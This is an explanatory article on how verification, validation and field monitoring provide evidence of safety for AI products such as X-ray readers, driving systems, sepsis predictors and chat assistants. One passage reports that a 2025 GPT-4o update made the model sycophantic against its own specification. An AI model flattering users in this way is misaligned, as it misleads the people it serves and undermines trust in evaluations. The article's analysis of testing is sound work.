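# How verification, validation and post-deployment monitoring generate evidence for AI product safety

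## Verification, validation and monitoring: what each can show

Verification, validation and post-deployment monitoring are the main ways a product's maker gathers evidence that it is safe. Verification means checking that the product meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that it does what its users need, safely, in its intended use. Monitoring means tracking how the product performs, and what harm results, once people are using it. Carmakers, medical device companies and software firms relied on all three long before their products contained any AI. They also apply to AI products, but fit them less well. In the United States, the rules on who must check what depend heavily on the kind of product.

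### Verification and validation

Suppose a company builds software that reads chest X-rays and marks suspicious spots for a doctor. The company's written requirement is that, on a set of stored test scans, the software must mark at least 95% of those that show a tumour and leave at least 90% of the healthy ones unmarked. When the company runs the test, the software just reaches both figures, so verification against that requirement is complete.

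A hospital then starts using the software. Half the scans in the test set showed a tumour, but only one in a hundred of the hospital's patients has one. Out of 1,000 patients, 10 have a tumour, and the software marks nine or ten of them. It also marks 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so only about one marked scan in eleven shows a tumour. After a week of false alarms, some doctors dismiss the marks. Others come to trust the software and look less carefully at unmarked scans, which is where any tumour it missed will be. The software still meets its requirement, which did not cover how doctors respond to the marks or how rare tumours are among the hospital's patients.

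The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) names both failures in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). The first is alert fatigue, and the second is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system over one's own knowledge. The regulators warn that such risks may develop over time and go undetected in both testing and early use. They also make the distinction central to the example: a maker can check a model on fresh data and the finished device against its design requirements, but clinical evaluation has to cover the whole device together with its user and the workflow around it. For software that advises a doctor, this suggests studying the doctor and the software working together.

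Machine-learning developers use "validation" in a different sense. They hold back part of their data, called the validation set, and use it to tune a model during training. A model can do well on a validation set before any doctor has seen it. IMDRF advises device makers to avoid this usage. For IMDRF, validation is objective evidence that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled".

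### Why learned software strains both

For decades engineers have drawn the development of complex systems as a V. On the left arm, they break requirements into designs and designs into parts. On the right arm, they test the parts and then the assembled system, each against the matching level on the left. In *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue that this scheme suits AI only to a limited extent, because AI reproduces a pattern of inputs and outputs from data without anyone specifying the relationship between them. In conventional braking software, an engineer can find the line of code that triggers the brakes and compare it with the requirement. A trained neural network has many numerical weights and no such line, so engineers verify it mostly by running it and counting its correct outputs.

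The requirements are also incomplete, so any check against them is incomplete. An engineer can specify a stopping distance to the metre, but nobody has written a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like, which is a large part of why developers train on examples.

No one can list all the inputs in advance, either. A self-driving car may encounter a mattress, a parade or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. One response, which Ullrich and colleagues describe in the German research project VVM, is to divide the open world into core scenarios that a team can design for and test. This makes the work manageable, but the result is only as good as the choice of scenarios.

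Updates are probably the most awkward part. A conventional bug fix changes a few lines of code, and engineers can often trace what those lines affect. Retraining can shift weights throughout a network, so an update meant to improve driving at night might worsen the handling of cyclists in daylight. Engineers call it a regression when a behaviour that worked in one version fails in a later one. Changes outside the model can also cause failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed.

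Under their rule, evidence counts only for the exact configuration that the developer tested. Whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, the developer should record the change and retest whatever it affects. This is sensible but hard to do with a trained network, because nobody can say with much confidence what a change affects. A cautious developer would retest everything, which takes more work with every release.

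### Hazard, exposure and other basic terms

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a driving system that fails to notice a stopped fire engine. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That is the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, adopt for advanced AI. Pan and colleagues put it as a product:

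risk ≈ (probability of a violation) × (average severity when one occurs)

A violation here is a breach of a safety rule. According to the paper, most failures of AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools, are benign, but a few are catastrophic. A low average can therefore hide a real chance of catastrophic failure.

Safety measures reduce risk but seldom remove it. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the maker has applied all of them, and anyone who releases a product accepts some.

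Intended use is the task, users and conditions for which the maker offers the product. For driving systems, the conditions are called the operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which the makers designed the system to work. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, day or night, but not in snow.

Counts of harm mean little without exposure, the amount of use over which the harm occurred. Ten crashes would be alarming over a thousand miles but might be an excellent record over a hundred million. Exposure for cars can be measured in miles. For AI agents, Pan and colleagues suggest hours of task time or the number of calls to software tools. They illustrate the need for such a measure using California's records of "disengagements", occasions when a test car left autonomous mode. The records list 479 disengagements for Waymo, Cruise,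 Pony AI and Zoox between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the companies by total disengagements gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile.

Judging a product's rate of harm requires a baseline rate to compare it with. For a driving system, the obvious baseline is the rate for human drivers, but that rate depends on which drivers, roads and crashes are counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) reported no consensus on how to evaluate these vehicles and found that studies comparing them with human drivers varied in scope and results.

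A recall is a formal action, reported to a regulator, to correct or remove a product already in use. For software, the correction is often an update, which a car may be able to install while parked at home.

### Who decides on release

An **automated driving system** is hardware and software that does all the driving within its operational design domain. Most new cars have only driver assistance, which a human must supervise. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, and manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles comply. None of those standards covers how well the software drives. In *Road Rules*, a speech at the start of 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, explained that a vehicle that meets the existing standards can therefore go onto public roads, whatever system drives it. The agency's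 main power comes after vehicles are on the road, when the law requires a recall if a driving system poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

However, some standards assume a human driver and even specify how hard a tester's foot presses the brake pedal, so a vehicle without pedals may need an exemption from NHTSA before its maker can sell it. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), NHTSA asked for public comment on how it should handle such requests. States and cities can also add their own operating rules, according to the online guide *U.S. Road ADS Approval and Reporting*.

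**AI medical devices**, by contrast, mostly undergo review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 by mid-2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came through the 510(k) route, for devices of moderate risk. The maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on the market. This comparison depends on the older device having been a sound choice. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can take another route, called de novo, and the riskiest need full premarket approval with clinical evidence.

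Whether the FDA regulates a piece of software depends more on the use its maker states than on the technology inside it. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (September 2026) reported a 510(k) clearance for an X-ray reader that runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to narrower tasks. The FDA does not regulate software for hospital administration or general wellness, nor does it regulate some software that advises doctors, provided that they can check the basis of its advice for themselves.

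Updates also create a weakness in the FDA's review. The Congressional Research Service explains that the agency judges a device at one moment and expects it to stay largely the same, while makers of AI devices expect to keep changing theirs. In 2022, Congress partly addressed this by letting a maker submit a plan of future changes and how it will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

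**Hosted models** are general-purpose AI models that run on their provider's servers, so the provider can change or withdraw a model for everyone at once. In the United States, providers largely decide on release themselves. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

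Pressure for outside checks has since grown. A September draft of a Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe AI models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (compared in American Enterprise Institute, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*). According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's law has companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can then verify their claims.

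Hosted general-purpose models are also difficult to validate because validation needs an intended use and these models have thousands. An approval rule would not fix this. Ziosi and colleagues argue that developers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature because what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools and the systems around it. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

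A cleared X-ray reader may well have gone through less testing than a robotaxi or a hosted model, but unlike them, it needed someone other than its maker to agree that the testing was enough.

### The cycle from requirements to remedy

Verification, validation and monitoring belong to a loop, and each step in it supports a different claim.

| Step | What goes in | What the maker can claim afterwards |
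|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Intended use, known hazards, acceptance criteria (conditions, set in advance, that the evidence must meet) | What "safe enough" will mean for this product; nothing yet about performance |
| Verification | One fixed version and the written requirements | This version met these requirements in these tests |
| Validation | Typical users, realistic conditions | These users could do the task safely with this version, in the conditions studied |
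| Release, often limited at first | Real users and surroundings | The product works outside the test setting, in the places it has reached |
| Monitoring | Logs, incident reports, exposure | Harm occurred at roughly this rate, as far as the records capture it |
| Remedy | A hazard found in the field and a change to address it | The change reduces the hazard, once new tests bear that out |

The claim "The product is safe" does not appear in the right-hand column. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence. The claim "Version 12 had fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers on the same streets last year" has all three, and someone could prove it wrong.

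Everything above the release row is a forecast. Ullrich and colleagues make this point about the robotaxi company Waymo, which treats its acceptance criteria as predicted values until its cars are in service, then reviews how the criteria performed. A developer may set out the forecast as a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe enough for a stated use, but it is still a forecast. Monitoring can show whether the forecast was right, but only after people have been exposed to whatever the tests missed. It can also miss failures that leave no record. A crash usually leaves one, but a tumour that both the software and the doctor overlooked may leave none until the patient falls ill.

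Makers should use monitoring findings to review the requirements, which doesn't always involve a new model. In IMDRF's version of the cycle, a maker that discovers incidents or drift (a change over time in a product's inputs, users or surroundings that can alter its performance) may go from the field data to planning and then directly to new verification and validation, without retraining. The fix might be a change to the labelling. For the X-ray reader, it might begin with a better requirement that there be no more than two false alarms for every real tumour when one patient in a hundred has a tumour and doctors are reading the scans. The current version would fail that requirement on the first day of testing, before release.

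## Verification before release: testing against written requirements

The team first lists the ways the product could hurt people. For each one, it writes at least one requirement, such as "no more than two false alarms for every real tumour", and attaches a measurable test to each requirement. It then records which tests the product passed and assesses the risk left by those it failed.

### From hazard to pass mark

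To find hazards, engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis. For each part of a product, they ask how it could fail, what would cause the failure, how anyone would notice and what would limit the damage. Pan and colleagues extend this method to AI agents, which can fail even when each of their outputs looks plausible. An agent might pick the wrong software tool, rely on outdated memory or retry without limit. Agents built on the same model also tend to fail together, so a team can't multiply the agents' individual failure rates to show that a joint failure is unlikely.

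The table follows one hazard for each of three products. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | Driving system | Scan reader | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a stopped fire engine | The software leaves a tumour unmarked and the doctor misses it | A user describes a heart attack and the assistant suggests rest |
| Requirement | Stop or change lanes in time for any emergency vehicle stopped ahead, throughout the operational design domain | Mark scans that show a tumour, including small tumours | Tell any user with these symptoms to call emergency services, before any other advice |
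| Test | 2,000 simulated approaches | 1,000 tumour scans from hospitals that supplied no training data | 1,000 prompts, with another AI model grading the answers |
| Pass mark | No collision in at least 99% of approaches | At least 95% marked, overall and for small tumours alone | At least 99% of answers comply |

Suppose the driving system avoids a collision in 1,988 of the 2,000 approaches, or 99.4%, and so passes. But all 12 collisions happened among the 120 approaches in heavy rain at night, where the car failed one time in ten. If a car meets a stopped fire engine in those conditions once every 100,000 miles, this hazard alone would cause about one collision per million miles. The team could fix the software, exclude rainy nights from the operational design domain or accept the risk. That choice is a release decision, for which Waymo has twelve criteria. The encounter rate is an estimate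 and may well be the least certain number in the calculation. A better pass mark would have set a separate limit for each kind of weather.

### Keeping the test data separate

A test score means little if the model has already seen the answers, so developers need test data that is separate from the training data and the validation set used for tuning. They should hold it back until the end to prevent leakage, which occurs when information from the test data reaches the model or its developers too early and inflates the score.

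It is easy to let medical images from the same patient into both the training and test data. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) trained four kinds of neural network to tell three types of tumour apart, using a public collection of 3,064 brain images from 233 patients. They split the data either by patient, which kept all of a patient's images in one set, or by image, which left nearly every patient with images in both. Accuracy, averaged over the tumour types, was 92.5% to 94.6% when the data was split by patient and 96.7% to 98.2% when it was split by image. For one network, the error rate fell from 6.1% to 1.8%. The experiment did not settle whether the networks recognised individual patients or picked up on similar anatomy and scanner settings.

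The effect can be much larger. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites earlier work on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease in which randomly splitting brain images inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%. Patient overlap between training and test data also seems to be common. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 test images in a public brain-tumour collection to their source and found that 192 came from patients who also had images in the training data.

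Inflating a score by even a few points can change the result when a system is near the pass mark. With four points of inflation, a scan reader that catches 92% of tumours would appear to catch 96% and pass the test in the table.

Language model developers have a related problem, because published tests can end up in their models' training data. According to *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that set of coding problems because the scores increasingly reflected how much of the set a model had seen in training.

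### Regression suites and robustness tests

Teams run a collection of tests, called a regression suite, on every new version to catch regressions. Leakage is a risk here too, because a team that keeps adjusting the product until the suite passes gradually tunes it to those tests.

A higher pass rate can also hide new failures. Suppose version 12 passes 960 of 1,000 tests and version 13 passes 970. Version 13 may have fixed 25 failures and introduced 15 new ones, some of which may involve cyclists, so the team has to compare the versions test by test. Testers also have to run each of a chat assistant's tests several times, because its answers vary. Pan and colleagues propose "all-of-k" reporting, which counts a task as passed only if the system succeeds on all k attempts. An assistant that gets a question right 95% of the time will get it right ten times in a row only about 60% of the time.

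Test suites grow as teams find failures. According to Ullrich and colleagues, Tesla has more than 200 automatic triggers that look for cases in which a neural network in a customer's car misjudges its surroundings. The company labels the data, updates its tests and retrains the network. The new network has to pass the tests before it goes back into cars in shadow mode, where it runs on live inputs without controlling anything. A suite built this way is good at preventing old failures from returning, but it provides much less evidence about new ones.

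Robustness tests change the inputs and check whether the output is still correct. A tester might darken an image, add sensor noise or put typing errors into a prompt. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs come from a different country. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that read 96% of German road signs correctly but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the comparison used only sign types that Germany shares with each country.

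Engineers can also use a program to search for the small input change most likely to cause an error. Finding an error shows that the network is fragile, but a failed search may only mean that the method was too weak. The competition included problems with hidden errors that standard search methods have trouble finding.

### Mathematical proofs about small networks

A proof covers every input in a stated range, including those no tester would have tried. A well-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing the situation. A requirement might be that the network never advises a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away and slower.

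The verification program starts with the range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could produce. If nothing in the final range breaks the requirement, the requirement is proved. If the range is too loose to tell, the program can split the inputs into smaller ranges and try again. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

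The work of verification can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Each neuron in these networks can be on or off, so 300 neurons allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. When researchers first tried to verify ACAS Xu, some of the problems took days and others never finished. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model, and some of its tasks involved changing a single pixel. To include vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network, that benchmark used versions cut down to two or three layers, which classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

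Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but some cases remain unresolved. One such network in Ladner and colleagues' report classified 83.5% of a standard set of small images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verification program could prove that the classification would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to two brightness steps out of 255. For another 6.6%, the program ran for 1,000 seconds without reaching a result. A wider network classified 85.4% of the unaltered images correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3% and the unresolved share rose to 14.3%.

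Some conditions, such as "there is a stopped fire engine ahead", are also much harder to write as mathematics than "every pixel changes by up to two steps". One workaround is to attach an image generator to the network, so that the inputs become quantities such as an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce, but may leave out many that a camera could capture.

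A proof also holds for only one set of weights. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) note that fine-tuning a model voids any earlier proofs about it, and they did not expect formal safety proofs for complex driving AI at that stage. Verification tools have kept improving since, and the verifier that came second in 2026 was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Even with a faster verifier, someone would still have to define the terms in a requirement, such as what counts as a fire engine.

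For now, proofs are probably most useful for small parts of a larger product. One benchmark in the competition uses a tiny network that could screen messages for a chatbot, for instance by recognising when a user asks whether it is human. The program tries to prove that the network recognises every point in a region of numbers representing rewordings of the question. The proof does not cover the separate language model that turns the words into those numbers.

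### Scenario tests and simulation

Engineers mostly use scenarios to test a whole driving system. They set up a situation, such as a fire engine stopped just after a bend, and vary the speed, light, weather and surrounding traffic. A simulator can run thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage on a road.

A fixed list of scenarios contains only what its writers thought of. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) try to overcome this limit with a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic from recordings of real driving and then adds rare mistakes. Each mistake has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, when a driver comes within 20 metres of a car moving at least 5 metres per second more slowly, the driver may run into it. The simulator makes such events more common where they would test the system most. Sun and colleagues report that this makes estimating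 crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Because the simulated road users react to one another, one mistake can lead to a situation that nobody scripted, which is an advantage over testing from a list. But people still decide which kinds of mistake to include, and the estimated crash rate depends on how realistic the simulated people are. If simulated pedestrians are more predictable than real ones, the car will look safer than it is. Ullrich and colleagues therefore recommend returning gradually from simulation to real roads, correcting both the simulator and the driving system along the way.

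### When another model does the grading

For a chat assistant, the requirements are often set out in a written behaviour policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's policy ranges from firm prohibitions to qualities such as empathy, and a program can't check for such qualities by comparing an answer with a stored one. Developers therefore often have another model grade the answers.

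In *SpecEval* (2025), one model turns each statement in a company's policy into test prompts, the model under test answers them, and a judge model scores whether the answers comply. The highest average score was 84%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's policy, and newer models may well do better. In the main comparison, though, the same model both answered the prompts and judged the answers. A model may misapply a rule in the same way when answering and when grading, so a high score is better evidence of consistency than of compliance. Having a written policy also does not ensure that a model follows it. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the company's specification.

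Graders also make ordinary mistakes, and these enter the score in a predictable way. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula. Let θ be the true share of answers that comply, q₁ the share of compliant answers that the grader passes, and q₀ the share of violations that it catches. Then

score = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Suppose 980 of an assistant's 1,000 answers comply with a policy. The grader passes 99% of the compliant answers and catches half of the 20 violations, so it flags about 10 good answers and 10 bad ones and reports 98% compliance. That score is correct only because the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. If the next version violates the policy 100 times in 1,000 answers, the grader flags 50 of the violations and about 9 good answers, and reports about 94% compliance when the true figure is 90%. The assistant has become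 five times as likely to break the policy, but the score shows only about half of the decline in compliance.

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards:

θ = (score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the second version, this gives (0.941 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.49, or 90%. The method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the error rates from a sample that people have also graded and includes the uncertainty from that sample in the result.

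The denominator measures the grader's quality. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. Because the correction divides by this number, it becomes unstable when the grader is poor. The same grader can also be better at judging one model than another. On biology exam questions, Fiedler found that one grader's quality was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the weaker model was better. The grader's quality could also differ between two versions of an assistant, so people should grade a sample of answers from each version.

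### Standards and the extended V-model

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) are writing a series of standards on testing AI. In Part 2, published in November 2025, they tell testers to choose tests of the data, the model and the whole system based on the system's risks (ISO/IEC, 2025). Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and Part 8 covers systems that produce text from prompts.

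Part 3, ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, is still a draft. It covers "verification and validation analysis", meaning formal methods, simulation and evaluation used alongside ordinary testing. One version went to a vote that ended in September 2025 and returned to the committee in October (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC registered a second version for approval in February 2026, and a catalogue entry lists it as a final draft (ISO/IEC, 2026). According to the 2025 text, verifying even basic properties of deep networks is computationally hard. That text did not prescribe a single approach for all AI systems, so a company could presumably follow it and still choose weak tests.

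Ullrich and colleagues' extended V-model is more specific about the order of work. It adds a step to the left arm of the V in which the team turns requirements into data specifications. For example, if the car must stop for fire engines at night, the team has to specify that the data include fire engines at night, some with their lights off and some half hidden behind a bus. The right arm has five evaluations: simulated test data, recorded real-world data, shadow mode, a closed test track and finally public roads. Verification can take place on the test track, but validation has to include driving on public roads. The proposal seems sensible, though Ullrich and colleagues only sketch how it would apply to driving and do not show that teams who use it build safer cars.

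### Hazards missing from the requirements

A clean verification record is weak evidence of safety. For example, a Waymo release passed its checks and then drove past stopped school buses. One reason the evidence is weak is that tests cannot reveal a missing requirement, which is the main weakness of verification. A driving system could pass every fire engine test and then drive over the hose running from the engine to a burning house, because nobody wrote a requirement about hoses. The test record would not show this gap, since it lists only results for existing requirements, and running more fire engine tests would not reveal it.

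The usual advice is that developers should update the requirements with what they find in the field. For example, after a car drives over a hose, the team writes a requirement about hoses, collects images of them, adds the case to the regression suite and retests. The extended V-model helps the team find the cause of the failure. If the data specification never mentioned hoses, the team has to change it. If it did, but the dataset contained hardly any, the team needs more data. Ullrich and colleagues argue that when an unforeseen hazard has caused or could cause a catastrophe, the system should lose its approval and its developers should start the whole cycle again with new requirements. They see a similar process in what happened to the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars hit a pedestrian.

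It is not obvious how broad the new requirement should be. "Do not drive over fire hoses" is easy to test but leaves out power cables and a surveyor's tape. "Do not drive over anything that people are using" includes all three, but no test set could come close to covering every object it applies to.

The reply also implies that someone may have to encounter the hazard before the requirement is written. This is tolerable when hazards tend to show up in shadow mode or as near misses, as a flattened hose might, but much less so when the first sign of a missing requirement is a death.

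## Validation before release: testing for the intended use

Validation is the best chance to find a missing requirement before release, because the intended users try the product on work like their own. The criteria for success depend on the product's purpose. For software that checks images for cancer, IMDRF suggests asking whether the output is accurate and useful to a doctor. For an automated insulin system, in which a model predicts blood glucose and another function sets the dose, the maker may need to show that the system improves patients' health. Errors matter less when a later step in the clinic would catch them.

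### Five kinds of medical study

The table ranks the main designs by how much a good result establishes, from least to most.

| Design | What the researchers do | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on stored cases | Run the software on old scans with known outcomes | The software can find the disease in data like these | Whether it works elsewhere |
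| Test at an outside hospital | Run it on records from a hospital that had no part in its development | Its accuracy carries over to other patients and equipment | What doctors do with the output |
| Study of doctors with and without the tool | Have doctors read the same cases both ways | Doctors read these cases better with the tool | Whether they would on an ordinary working day |
| Prospective study | Fix the measurements in advance, then follow new patients | The tool works in a live clinic, with its delays and missing data | Whether the tool caused any improvement in patients' health |
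| Randomised trial | Assign patients by chance to care with or without the tool | The tool caused the difference in outcomes | Other settings, later versions and very rare harms |

In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier screening mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose breast cancer was diagnosed between screening rounds. This is a quick, inexpensive way to learn whether software might catch what radiologists had missed. But every woman in the set had cancer, so the test could not show how many healthy women the software would flag. It also could not show whether a radiologist would have acted on the score.

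*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes a similar point about software that detects diabetic eye disease. Good results on stored photographs, checked against eye specialists' judgements, support the claim that the software can detect the disease in photographs. The claim that a particular clinic can use it to decide which patients to refer needs separate evidence.

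The cheapest way to include users in validation is to study doctors with and without the tool. Typically, each doctor reads the same scans twice, some weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. But the doctors know that no patient depends on their answers, and the test set usually contains far more disease than a clinic would see, so alert fatigue and automation bias may not show up. A prospective study, which often starts in shadow mode, comes closer to ordinary work.

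The ranking is only a rough guide. A rural hospital may learn more from a large test on its own patients than from a randomised trial at one university clinic.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff to high scores. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test on their own patients.

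*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic, the model's developer, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

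The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18%, but it caught only 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Only about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors were already treating most of the patients it caught. The model identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time in just 183 cases.

Much of the gap between the two AUC figures came from the definition of sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. That seems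 generous, since a model that predicts what doctors already suspect can score well without helping anyone. A later study of 77,000 patients, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model looked accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis.

Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

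Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better than the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

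The sepsis model still produced many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. At Michigan, the researchers also had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases, because those patients became ill within the first hour and did not yet have the blood count that the model needs for a reliable score.

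Circularity is also hard to avoid. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and cultures, but an alert may prompt those orders, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. They acknowledge this, though they found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after hospitals switched versions. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

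The original model may nevertheless have helped some patients. In 2019, an emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland randomly assigned patients to have their alerts shown or hidden. The analysis covered 598 patients, 285 of them with visible alerts, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Case Western Reserve University reported that patients with visible alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The study was small and covered one department, where pharmacists as well as doctors received the alerts. But it suggests that even a mediocre predictor can be useful if its warnings reach someone who acts on them, a benefit that a test of accuracy alone would not measure.

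### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers ran a much larger randomised trial, called MASAI, of AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, with the software marking suspicious areas.

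The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These include cancers that the screening missed, and the researchers had to wait for the diagnoses before counting them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

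The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result narrowly met the criterion. Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, emphasised that there were 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. The trial did not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval is also compatible with an 18% increase. It did show that radiologists could do 44% less reading without interval cancers rising by 20% or more.

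The researchers also measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without, which gives

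sensitivity with AI = 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening. That would raise sensitivity even if some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, a problem called overdiagnosis. The European paper's expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which fits the panel's view. Longer follow-up, including of deaths, would provide more convincing evidence.

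MASAI tested version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, but the software had changed by the time the trial's final results appeared, almost five years after the first woman joined. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. In MASAI, the top score decided which mammograms got a second radiologist, so an update changes who gets a second reading. The randomised evidence is for version 1.7, although version 2.1 may well be better.

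### The public evidence for authorised devices

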